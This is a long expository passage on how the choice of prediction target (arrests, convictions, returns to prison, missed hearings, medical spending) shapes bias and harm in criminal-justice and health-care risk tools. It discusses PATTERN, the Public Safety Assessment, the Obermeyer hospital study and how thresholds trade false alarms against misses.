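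Comparisons between ethnic groups also depend on which event is counted. After three years, Hispanic prisoners were somewhat more likely than White prisoners to have a new arrest (65 against 63 per cent) or a return to prison (50 against 46 per cent), but the two groups were almost equally likely to have a new conviction. The gap between Black and White prisoners varied less, at 6.5 percentage points for arrest, 5.7 for conviction and 4.6 for return to prison.

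### Breaking the rules of parole

After one year, more people in the 2008 group had gone back to prison than had been convicted of a new crime. People on parole or probation must follow rules, such as keeping appointments and not leaving the state without permission. Breaking such a rule is a technical violation, and officials can send someone back to prison for it without a new criminal trial.

Technical violations have little effect on the arrest rate. When Antenangeli and Durose excluded arrests for parole and probation violations, the ten-year rate fell only from 81.9 to 80.5 per cent. Technical violations matter much more if the target is return to prison. More than three-quarters of the 2008 group left prison under supervision, and the rest had no supervision rules to break. Two people who behave identically can therefore have different chances of going back to prison, and a model trained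 on returns could rate people as more dangerous because they were supervised.

A legislature can also change this target without changing anyone's behaviour. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Recidivism Rates* compares people released in 2005 and 2012. The share who returned to prison within a year fell from 30.4 to 19.9 per cent, while the share arrested within five years fell only from 77 to 71 per cent. In the meantime, at least two dozen states had limited or banned reimprisonment for technical violations. The Council thinks this may explain a large part of the drop, but can't be sure because arrests for minor offences were also falling and the two groups differed in racial make-up. The Bureau warns in *Recidivism and Reentry* that its studies are not directly comparable, partly because they cover different states. Still, a model trained on the 2005 group would probably have overestimated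 how many of the 2012 group would return.

There is still a case for counting violations. When someone on parole commits a new crime, revoking parole can be quicker than prosecuting, and a measure that ignored revocations would miss the crime. The best solution would be to separate violations that involve a new offence from those that don't, if the records allow it.

### PATTERN and the request for convictions

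The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to assess the recidivism risk of people in federal prisons. The department developed PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to do this. Eligible prisoners earn up to ten days of credit towards early release for every thirty days of approved programmes, and those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn five more. The definition of recidivism therefore affects how long people stay in prison.

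PATTERN produces two scores. The general score predicts whether a person will return to federal prison custody or be arrested again within three years. Among traffic offences, only drunk or drugged driving counts. The violent score predicts an arrest for an act of violence in the same period. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, 46.8 per cent met the general definition within three years. For the violent definition, the figure was 18.9 per cent within three years and 7.8 per cent within one.

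Even "violent" needs a definition. The Department of Justice wrote that PATTERN's definitions mirror those of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, yet it gave firearms violations as an example of a violent offence. Antenangeli and Durose, at the Bureau, classed weapons offences as "public order" offences, along with drunk driving. In their study, 14 per cent of released prisoners had a weapons arrest within ten years, so the classification could affect many people. Illegal gun possession is a different event from hurting someone, though a developer who wants to predict shootings might reasonably count it as a warning sign.

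After the Department published the tool in 2019, some commenters asked it to count only convictions, because they thought it unfair to count people whom prosecutors never charged or courts acquitted. The Department considered this but kept counting arrests for several reasons, some stronger than others.

The Department's best reason for not training on convictions was missing data. Some states report both arrests and convictions to the Bureau of Prisons, while others report only arrests, and the Bureau cannot compel them to report convictions. It estimated that half of its reconviction data was missing. If the Department had trained the model on convictions, people arrested in states that don't report them would have been counted as successes, and the model could have treated living in those states as a sign of lower risk.

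Other officials in the same Department had better records, though. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism Patterns Explorer* reports that the necessary court data existed for 29 of the 30 states in its study of 2005 releases, and for 31 of the 34 in its study of 2012 releases. Those were samples of state prisoners, and assembling the data took years, so the Bureau of Prisons may not have been able to do the same for its own prisoners in time. But the gap seems to have been at least partly due to a lack of access and money.

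The Department also objected that courts take too long. It described a person arrested for murder two and a half years after release and convicted eight months later. A three-year count of convictions would miss this person, but only if the conviction itself must fall within the three years. The Bureau of Justice Statistics avoids the problem by counting any arrest within the period that later leads to a conviction, though this means waiting longer for the labels.

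The Department also kept the definition unchanged for continuity, so that it could compare recidivism from year to year, see which prison programmes work, and compare its figures with those of other federal agencies. These advantages have nothing to do with which record is the best sign of danger. The Department could have kept publishing arrest rates for comparison while training the tool on something else.

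It rejected return to federal prison as the sole measure for a better reason. Someone who left federal prison and was then convicted of murder in a state court would have counted as a success.

Critics also expected violations of supervised release, the federal system's equivalent of parole, to count disproportionately against Black and Hispanic people. The Department of Justice responded in *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) with figures for 222,970 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. A violation was the only recorded failure for 7.9 per cent of White, 7.3 per cent of Black and 7.5 per cent of Hispanic people. The Department concluded that leaving violations out would increase racial disparity.

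This only partly answers the critics. The figure for "other" people, meaning Asian and Native American prisoners, was 13.8 per cent, which the Department does not address in its conclusion. Similar rates also don't show that officers treated similar behaviour alike. The rates could be equal if officers watched one group more closely but that group broke fewer rules.

### How PATTERN's errors change direction

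The law requires an annual check of whether PATTERN is accurate and racially neutral. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. The tool predicted its targets well overall. When a person who later met the definition is paired at random with a person who did not, PATTERN gives the first a higher score about three times in four.

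The researchers then compared people of different races who had the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each group met the definition within three years than White people of the same sex with the same score.

| Group | General recidivism, men | Violent recidivism, men | General recidivism, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 less | nearly 5 more | 7.9 less |
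| Hispanic | 4.3 less | 1.3 more | 4.4 less |
| Asian | 9.3 less | no significant difference | 9.9 less |
| Native American | 12.5 more | no significant difference | 11.1 more |

PATTERN's general score overstates the risk of Black men relative to White men, while its violent score understates it. The general score's overstatement had grown since the previous year's review for both Black men and Black women. Whether PATTERN is biased against Black men therefore depends on which target is meant. Both results are based on recorded events, mostly arrests, so they also reflect any racial differences in the chance of arrest.

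In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction after all. The National Institute of Justice thinks training on it could reduce some of the racial differences in prediction, though it did not know when the data would be ready. The state figures give some reason for caution, since the gap between Black and White prisoners was almost as large for convictions as for arrests. But that comparison doesn't hold scores constant, and federal prisoners may differ from state prisoners.

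### What convictions add and remove

The formula for arrests extends to convictions. As before, *p* is the chance that a person offends, and *a* and *b* are the chances that police arrest someone who did and someone who did not. Let *c* be the chance that the arrest of an offender leads to a conviction, and *d* the chance that the arrest of an innocent person does. Then

$$P(\text{conviction}) = a\,c\,p + b\,d\,(1-p)$$

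In an earlier example, 10 per cent of people offended, and police arrested 30 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. More than a third of the arrests were mistakes. If courts convict 70 per cent of the guilty people arrested and 10 per cent of the innocent ones, the chance of conviction is 0.021 + 0.0018 = 0.0228, and only about 8 per cent of the convictions are mistakes.

Suppose people near a second courthouse behave in the same way and police make the same arrests, but prosecutors drop more cases, so only 50 per cent of the guilty people arrested are convicted. The chance of conviction falls to 0.0168. A model trained to predict conviction that can distinguish the two places will rate people near the second courthouse as about a quarter less risky, while one trained to predict arrest would rate both groups the same.

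Using convictions removes many false accusations, but it also means that the habits of prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges affect who is counted as an offender. It still counts innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail, and it misses offenders whom police never caught or whose victims won't testify.

Official statistics in England and Wales use a measure of this kind. The Ministry of Justice counts a "proven reoffence" when someone commits an offence within a one-year follow-up period and is convicted or cautioned for it during that year or the following six months. A caution is a formal police warning given to someone who admits the offence. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, one of the four tools that Zilka and colleagues compared, predicts proven reoffending.

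The word "proven" makes clear that the figure excludes unproven offences, which "recidivism" does not do in most American documents. Including cautions adds minor offences that never reach a court, although it also lets the police partly decide who counts as a reoffender. The extra six months allow for much of the delay that worried the Justice Department.

A six-month wait after a one-year follow-up only partly allows for the time it takes to prove an offence. The authorities have eighteen months to prove an offence committed on the first day of the follow-up, but only six months for one committed on the last day. Serious cases usually take longest, so the measure is more likely to miss a rape than a shop theft. A court backlog would also lower the official reoffending rate even if nobody's behaviour improved. A two-year wait would catch more of the serious cases, but the figures would be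 older by the time anyone could use them.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release someone before trial. The Arnold Foundation, a private charity, paid for its development. The tool predicts three outcomes separately: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. A judge sees a score from one to six for each of the first two and a warning flag for the third.

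Scoring the outcomes separately has a clear advantage over a single score for "pretrial failure", because they call for different responses. A lift to court may help someone who is likely to miss a hearing, but it wouldn't prevent an attack on a former partner. Separate scores also let the judge, rather than the developer, decide how a missed hearing compares with an assault. However, the general arrest score, like PATTERN, still counts shoplifting and robbery as the same outcome.

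The tool's early documents called the second and third outcomes "new criminal activity" and "new violent criminal activity". Its current documents call them "new criminal arrest" and "new violent criminal arrest". The new names more accurately describe what the tool predicts, but they don't change anyone's score and may not change judges' decisions.

The follow-up period lasts until the case ends, which suits the decision because that is the period the judge is deciding about. But it makes risk depend on how fast the court works. If a defendant has a 2 per cent chance of arrest each month, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, when the case takes six months, and about 30 per cent when it takes eighteen. A county could therefore lower its defendants' measured risk by hiring more judges to finish cases sooner. A fixed period would avoid this, but it would count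 some arrests after the trial, which have no bearing on pretrial release.

### Missing a hearing and running away

Court records show who missed a hearing, but the legal question is often whether a defendant will flee. In *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), the legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin argues that courts and risk tools treat several different problems as one. Some defendants flee the jurisdiction, and others stay in the area but deliberately avoid the court. Many more simply miss a date, cause the system little trouble, and can easily be brought back.

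Gouldin's distinction matters because each group needs a different remedy. A court might take the passport of someone who plans to leave the country, but a person who forgot the date needs a reminder. A tool trained on missed hearings gives both the same label, and since ordinary absences are far more common than flight, it will mostly learn to predict ordinary absences. The people it flags are quite likely to have unstable housing or unpredictable shifts, while it may rate someone with savings and a second home abroad as low risk.

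Experiments with reminders support the distinction. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied people in New York City summonsed for low-level offences. A clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13 per cent, and text messages by 21 per cent. A text message is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has decided to flee, so many of the absences were probably not flight. The remaining absences were not necessarily deliberate, since some people will have read the message but had no way to get to court. The figures may not apply to people facing long prison sentences, who have more reason to flee.

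The same researchers found in laboratory experiments that members of the public see missed court dates as more intentional than criminal justice professionals do. That could make a label like "flight risk" particularly misleading when the data record only absences. Text reminders also change how often people miss court, so a model trained on cases from before a court started sending them will overestimate how many people miss their dates.

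Illinois addresses the question in its Pretrial Fairness Act, which abolished cash bail when it took effect in September 2023. The Act lets judges detain some defendants who pose a high likelihood of "willful flight", which it defines as "intentional conduct with a purpose to thwart the judicial process to avoid prosecution". Isolated missed hearings alone are not evidence of that risk, but a pattern of deliberate evasion may be. Judges may also consider whether a defendant tried to contact the court or remedy the absence.

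The version legislators passed in 2021 was narrower. It covered evading prosecution "by concealing oneself", and they amended it before it took effect. A defendant who moved abroad and lived there openly might not have qualified under the first wording but clearly could under the second. The legislature could not have chosen between them by studying court records, because the disagreement was about what should justify jail.

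The Illinois statute's definition of wilful flight fits poorly with the usual way of scoring failure to appear. The Public Safety Assessment gives up to seven points for failure to appear, and two missed hearings in the past two years account for four of them, whatever the reasons. An Illinois judge may still find the score useful for deciding who should get reminders or help with transport, but it is weak evidence of wilful flight. A developer who wanted to predict wilful flight as the statute defines it would need someone to read old case files and judge why each defendant stayed away, and the reason is probably missing from many of those files.

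## Who is harmed when the proxy is wrong

Who is harmed by a proxy error depends on the error's direction and on what the institution does with a high score. Suppose a court jails a man as a flight risk because people like him often miss hearings. He loses his freedom because the court treated missing a hearing as the same thing as running away. If the court used the same score to decide who gets a text reminder, the mistake would do him almost no harm.

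| | The proxy overstates the construct | The proxy understates the construct |
|---|---|---|
| **A high score brings a burden, such as detention** | The person goes to jail despite posing little danger. | The person goes free despite being dangerous, and whoever they harm pays for it. |
| **A high score brings a benefit, such as extra care** | The person gets help they need less than others do, and someone sicker may go without. | The person goes without help they need. |

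"Overstates" and "understates" here mean relative to other people. If a hospital with a fixed number of places gives the last one to a fairly healthy patient, it turns away a sicker one. But a county that jails everyone above a certain score can lock up too many people without releasing anyone more dangerous.

The same error in a proxy can help a person in one setting and harm them in another. The Allegheny Housing Assessment gives homeless people priority partly based on how likely they are to be jailed within a year. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood would tend to move its homeless residents up the housing queue, but it would count against them in a bail court that used a tool trained on arrests.

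### A care programme that predicted spending

The best evidence on the benefit row comes from health care. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial models to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, these models score about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine them because the firms that sell them keep the details secret.

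In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a model used at a large academic hospital. The hospital gave them the model's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015, and they could also see its inputs, its target and the patients' medical records. The target was total medical spending in the coming year, and the inputs came from insurance claims and included past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45 per cent.

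The model predicted spending, its target, well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' later costs were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. A hospital that checked the model only against spending would have found almost no bias.

Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. The difference in diabetes was large enough to imply 30 per cent higher mortality, according to earlier research cited in the study.

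Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58 per cent more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Their care also involved more spending on emergency visits and dialysis and less on specialists. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the lower costs. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to Black patients' relationships with doctors. In one experiment they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

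Spending was still a reasonable proxy to try, because it appears in every insurance claim and the programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### What a different target would have changed

The study's best-known figure, that fixing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers took the White patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients nearest the cutoff were equally ill. They compared patients by the illnesses they turned out to have that year, information no model could have had in advance. The figure therefore indicates how large the error was, but a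 hospital that changed its model's target should expect a smaller effect.

Retraining gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers fitted a new model to each of the three targets that Watson-Daniels and colleagues later compared on synthetic data. They then used each model to select the top 3 per cent of patients. The table shows how much of the hospital's total spending and illness these patients accounted for.

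| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money seems to have a better target than total costs. Programmes of this kind save money by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on primary care. Compared with the model trained on total costs, the model trained on avoidable costs identified more avoidable spending and selected 50% more Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions identified almost as much avoidable spending as the total-costs model, and nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

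Doctors had a say in who enrolled and had information about each patient, so they could have corrected some of the model's errors, but they mostly left them in place. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

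The study did not measure how much health the excluded patients lost. Like the hospital, it assumed that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, but a patient with advanced disease might gain less from a nurse's attention than someone whose diabetes is starting to get out of control. Need is therefore also a proxy for benefit, though it seems a much better one than spending.

### What firms, regulators and researchers did next

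The researchers contacted the company that made the model, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment, and the researchers describe putting an improved target into the product as a goal for a later version.

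The study did not say which company the model came from, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identified it as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. In October 2019, New York regulators told the company to stop using the model or provide evidence against the study's claims. They wrote in their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the model "appears to inherently prioritize white patients" because it relied on past spending.

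Some of the researchers went on to help other organisations look for the same problem. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *UChicago releases playbook to eliminate AI bias in healthcare*, these included Brigham and Women's Hospital and the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, report that models with the wrong target were far more common in this work than models that had the right target but predicted it badly for some groups. Several of their examples involve harms quite different from those of the spending model:

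- Emergency departments decide whom to see first partly by predicting how many resources a patient will use. Patients of some races and with some kinds of insurance use fewer resources at the same level of urgency, so they may wait longer.
- Clinics predict who will miss an appointment, but the records don't separate people who chose not to come from people who couldn't get there. If the clinic double-books those it expects to miss, a high score is a burden, and people without reliable transport bear it.
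- Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and they miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups. A model trained on their grades would understate those patients' disease.

A hospital that has only spending data can still reduce the harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models that predict spending. The smaller one, which left out past costs and demographic facts, found more high-need patients than the fuller one and also enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. Suppose two patients have the same three illnesses, but one spent $12,000 last year and the other spent $6,000 because she couldn't get to a specialist. A model that includes past spending will predict that the first will cost more again, while a model without it has to rely on their illnesses and will give them similar scores.

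This remedy depends on the diagnoses being right. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded illnesses, so neither a smaller model nor a target based on chronic conditions will identify her. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and recommends checking a model against several measures of health, because each measure misses some patients.

Later research has tried to make bad targets easier to spot. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) measured how readily a model learns from Black and White patients' data. Among high-risk patients, the two groups differed considerably on this measure when high risk was defined by predicted costs. The difference disappeared when high risk was defined by predicted chronic conditions, though differences remained among low-risk patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in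 health datasets* (2024) recommends that people who publish health data record who chose the labels and flag any labels at high risk of bias. It gives health care cost, used to estimate need, as an example of a proxy label.

In July 2024 New York's financial regulator told insurers to test their models for unfair discrimination. If a model affects one group disproportionately, insurers must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. That alternative could be a model with a different target. But the guidance concerns underwriting and pricing, so it does not obviously cover a model used to pick patients for extra care.

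Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A federal rule under the Act (Federal Register, 2024) covers "patient care decision support tools", which include predictive models (McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*). The rule requires providers to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking inputs is an awkward way to find a bad target. The spending model would probably have fallen under the rule because it used age and sex, but a hospital that checked only for race would have found nothing wrong. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

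Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that best fits this case. Under it, a neutral practice can count as discrimination if it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended that. Nobody claimed that Optum or the hospital set out to disadvantage Black patients, so a complaint about the target would have had to rest largely on its effects. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the federal health department's use of the doctrine under Title VI, the main federal ban on racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. The rule leaves the department with less power to make hospitals change their targets. It may also weaken Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination, which is based on Title VI.

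### What detention does to a defendant

When a bail tool overstates someone's danger, the harm is detention, and it can last well beyond the trial. Researchers can't measure it simply by comparing people whom judges jailed with people whom they released, because judges tend to jail those with weaker prospects. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang dealt with this in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018). In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, it is largely a matter of chance which bail judge a defendant sees, and some judges are stricter than others. Defendants who see strict judges should therefore resemble those who see lenient ones, and any later difference between the two groups probably comes from detention. In its simplest form, the estimate is

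$$\text{effect of detention on conviction} = \frac{\text{conviction rate (strict)} - \text{conviction rate (lenient)}}{\text{detention rate (strict)} - \text{detention rate (lenient)}}$$

The study found that releasing defendants within three days of the bail hearing lowered their chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. Release also raised their chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about nine percentage points. Invented rates can show how the conviction effect is calculated. If strict judges detained 60 per cent of defendants and lenient ones 50 per cent, and the conviction rates were 51.4 and 50 per cent, dividing the 1.4-point difference in convictions by the 10-point difference in detention would give an effect of 14 percentage points.

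Detention had no clear net effect on crime, because it prevented some offences while people were in jail but made them more likely to be arrested again after their cases ended. The study measured crime by counting new arrests, so its measure has the same weaknesses as the outcome the tools predict.

In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson compared detained and released misdemeanor defendants in Harris County, Texas, adjusting for many details of the case and the person. Detained defendants were 25 per cent more likely to plead guilty and 43 per cent more likely to get a jail sentence. After eighteen months, detention was associated with a 30 per cent increase in new felony charges. The adjustment may have missed some differences between the two groups, although a separate comparison based on the timing of bail hearings gave results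 in the same direction.

The estimates based on strict and lenient judges apply to defendants about whom judges disagree. A change in score is also most likely to affect how these defendants are treated, so the estimates are relevant to proxy errors. But neither study could separate defendants who would have offended from those who would not, and the average harm may differ between the two groups.

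Such an error can also create evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a man who is unlikely to offend gets a high score because he lives on a heavily policed street. He goes to jail, pleads guilty to get out, and loses his job. If police arrest him again, the tool will add points for the conviction.

A detained defendant's original score may never look wrong, because he had no chance to show what he would have done if released. Researchers could discover the spending model's error because the patients it passed over still had blood tests and diagnoses. There is no comparable record for a detained defendant, while a released defendant who attacks someone may end up in the news.

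### Victims whom the records leave out

When the proxy understates danger, other people bear the cost. Suppose a county detains everyone whose chance of arrest for a certain offence is at least *t*. As before, let *p* be the chance that a person commits the offence and *a* the chance that police arrest someone who does. If police never arrest the innocent, the county detains a person only when

$$a\,p \ge t, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{t}{a}$$

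The less often an offence leads to an arrest, the more dangerous a person has to be before the county acts. In Memphis, 26 per cent of the simple assaults that police knew about led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in Nashville. If the threshold were a 15 per cent predicted chance of arrest, a defendant in Nashville would reach it with a 28 per cent chance of committing an assault, but one in Memphis only with a 58 per cent chance. People in Memphis would therefore have to live with defendants about twice as dangerous.

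The difference between offences is even larger. Counting unreported crimes, about 35 per cent of aggravated assaults lead to an arrest, compared with about 6 per cent of rapes. If the county detained people whose predicted chance of arrest was at least 5 per cent, it would detain a man with a 14 per cent chance of committing an aggravated assault, but would detain a potential rapist only if his chance of committing a rape reached 83 per cent. These calculations assume one offence per person and a tool that predicts arrest perfectly, so they exaggerate the gap for repeat offenders. They still show how a tool trained on arrests could give less protection to victims of crimes that rarely lead to arrest.

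Black patients in the care programme had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. In Memphis, most of the people facing a higher threshold for protection would also be Black.

More detention would not necessarily make those victims safer, given the evidence from Harris County. A police visit, a protective order or help with moving might do more. But the tool can't prompt any of these measures if it never flags the person threatening the victim.

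### Those who choose and those who pay

There are several arguments that a proxy's errors can be unjust as well as harmful. One is that the people who pick a target seldom go to jail or miss medical care because of it, but they save money if they pick a convenient one. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that agencies often have no say even in whether a purchased tool errs toward false positives or false negatives.

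Whoever chooses the target sometimes profits from it. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs in order to enrol. In an example they quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have paid one poor student's tuition and splits it among four richer students, who might otherwise go elsewhere but will pay the rest of their tuition. The university gains an extra $240,000 over four years. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate, the poor student loses the scholarship because the university chose to predict something other than need.

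This argument suggests that people who don't bear the harm of a wrong choice may look less hard for errors than the people affected would. It can't show that every choice they make is wrong, since people who make public policy often don't bear its harms either. Optum's model fits this explanation. After outsiders found the problem, a new label removed most of it in a test that used the same inputs and training method. The fix was apparently not very difficult, but nobody at the company seems to have had enough reason to look for it.

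One kind of error can harm judges, because the public may blame them if someone they release commits a serious crime. They face much less blame for jailing someone harmless. So they have reason to want a tool that rarely misses a dangerous person, but not much reason to care whether it exaggerates the danger others pose.

### Making the same people pay twice

A wrong proxy can also add to an earlier injustice. If police watched a neighbourhood too closely in the past, its residents have already suffered unnecessary stops and arrests, and a tool trained on those arrests harms them again. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues more generally that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if they had no part in it.

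Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues apply a related idea to risk assessment in *Layers of Bias* (2019). They distinguish three layers of problems. The top layer is whether a model's scores are equally accurate for different groups, the middle is whether the data are sound, and the bottom is whether it is fair to judge a person by statistics about a group. Equal accuracy means little if either of the lower layers fails. The spending model, for example, predicted costs with about equal accuracy for Black and White patients, but its target understated Black patients' needs.

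In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against Alabama's minimum height and weight requirement for prison guards. The state defended the requirement as a proxy for strength, but it excluded many more women than men. The *Playbook* notes that the prison system could have tested strength directly.

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that fixing the data would not be enough. All prediction relies on the past, so in a racially unequal society it will carry past inequality into the future. Suppose that poverty and bad schools, partly the result of discrimination, have made some people more likely to offend. A model trained on a perfect record of crime would still give them higher scores, so people whom society had treated badly would go to jail more often even without any proxy error.

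The scope of the argument depends on whether the wrong is mismeasurement or making disadvantaged people bear further burdens. A better target would solve mismeasurement, but even a perfect target would not solve the second problem, so in that case the objection is to detention based on predictions.

Mayson's proposals address both. She argues that the law should specify more clearly which risks matter, and that the state should not coerce people because of a risk it can't measure without racial distortion. Where it can measure the risk, it should respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. In the two-by-two table, this moves people from the burden row to the benefit row. Someone whose score is too high because of past policing would then get more help than they needed instead of going to jail, though this would leave less for others who might have used it.

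Accurate prediction can help repair past injustice when a high score brings a benefit. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker on average, and some of that illness probably resulted from earlier disadvantage. They would receive more care under a model that predicted illness correctly, because they were sicker.

The duty not to make past injustice worse is harder to apply when both sides have suffered it. In Memphis, an arrest-based tool might score a Black defendant too low to be detained because police there solve few assaults. His potential victims, most of them also Black, live with the effects of the same poor policing. Correcting the error would raise his score, but leaving it alone would expose them to danger, so the duty doesn't settle what the county should do.

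### Would people be better off without the tool?

Defenders of risk assessment can accept all of this and still argue that someone whom the proxy treats unfairly might have been worse off before a judge with no tool. Judges also predict, and they too know defendants mainly through police and court records. Mayson makes this point against people who want to abolish algorithms, since a judge's intuition also relies on the past. A simulation based on New York bail cases suggests that a model could jail fewer people, including fewer Black defendants, without increasing missed court dates.

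This is a good reply if it holds for the people who bear the errors, since an improvement on average could still leave them worse off. The hospital study allows a rough comparison between the people the hospital enrolled and those it would have enrolled if it had filled the same number of places by following a model exactly.

| How the hospital fills its places | Black share of patients enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
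|---|---|---|
| As it did in practice | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted spending | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Despite its poor target, the model that predicted spending would have reached considerably more illness than the hospital did, which supports its defenders. But it would not have increased the Black share of places, so the patients whose illness the proxy understated would have gained less than the overall figure suggests. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate the model from doctors' own judgement, because the doctors had seen the original model's scores and eligibility rules affected who could enrol.

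There is a different objection to the reply, based on the bottom row. Even if predicting spending is better than leaving the choice to doctors, a hospital that could predict health instead would have little excuse for keeping the worse target. A county can't produce a similar row for danger. But before it tells the people it detains that they would have done no better without the tool, it can at least compare a tool trained to predict any arrest with one trained to predict arrests for violence, and compare both with its judges' past decisions.

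## Weighing false alarms against misses

Whoever sets a tool's threshold has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and can use a little algebra to turn that judgement into a number.

### The exchange rate in a threshold

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the chance that the bad outcome will happen if the county does nothing. Flagging someone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the flag is a mistake only if the outcome would not have happened. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of *pM*. The county should therefore flag a person when

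$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Suppose four people each have a 25 per cent chance of offending. On average, jailing all four leads to three false alarms, and releasing them all leads to one miss, which is equally bad.

The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A judge who jails everyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of offending is acting as if one miss were as bad as nine false alarms.

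Jeffrey wanted this division of labour for the vaccine, with the modeller supplying *p* and officials supplying *F* and *M*. *F* and *M* can't be derived from the data. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 7* lists questions that toolmakers should not answer alone, including when risk to society outweighs the harm of detention.

Sometimes a vendor sets the balance between false alarms and misses by choosing the default threshold. Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, which came with a confidence threshold of 80 per cent. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union used that default, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. Amazon's guide recommended 99 per cent for many police uses, so a police force that kept the default for those uses would have accepted many more false alarms than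 Amazon advised.

### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's probation department deliberately chose an exchange rate between false alarms and misses. In 2005 it asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the people it supervised would commit murder. A typical officer had 150 to 200 cases, and the department wanted to move the most dangerous people to a special unit with small caseloads, therapy and help with job skills.

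Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) explain in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* how they arrived at their ratio of misses to false alarms. Officials thought overlooking a future killer was very serious. Wrongly flagging someone did not trouble them much, because the main loss was the cost of extra services, which might help the person anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

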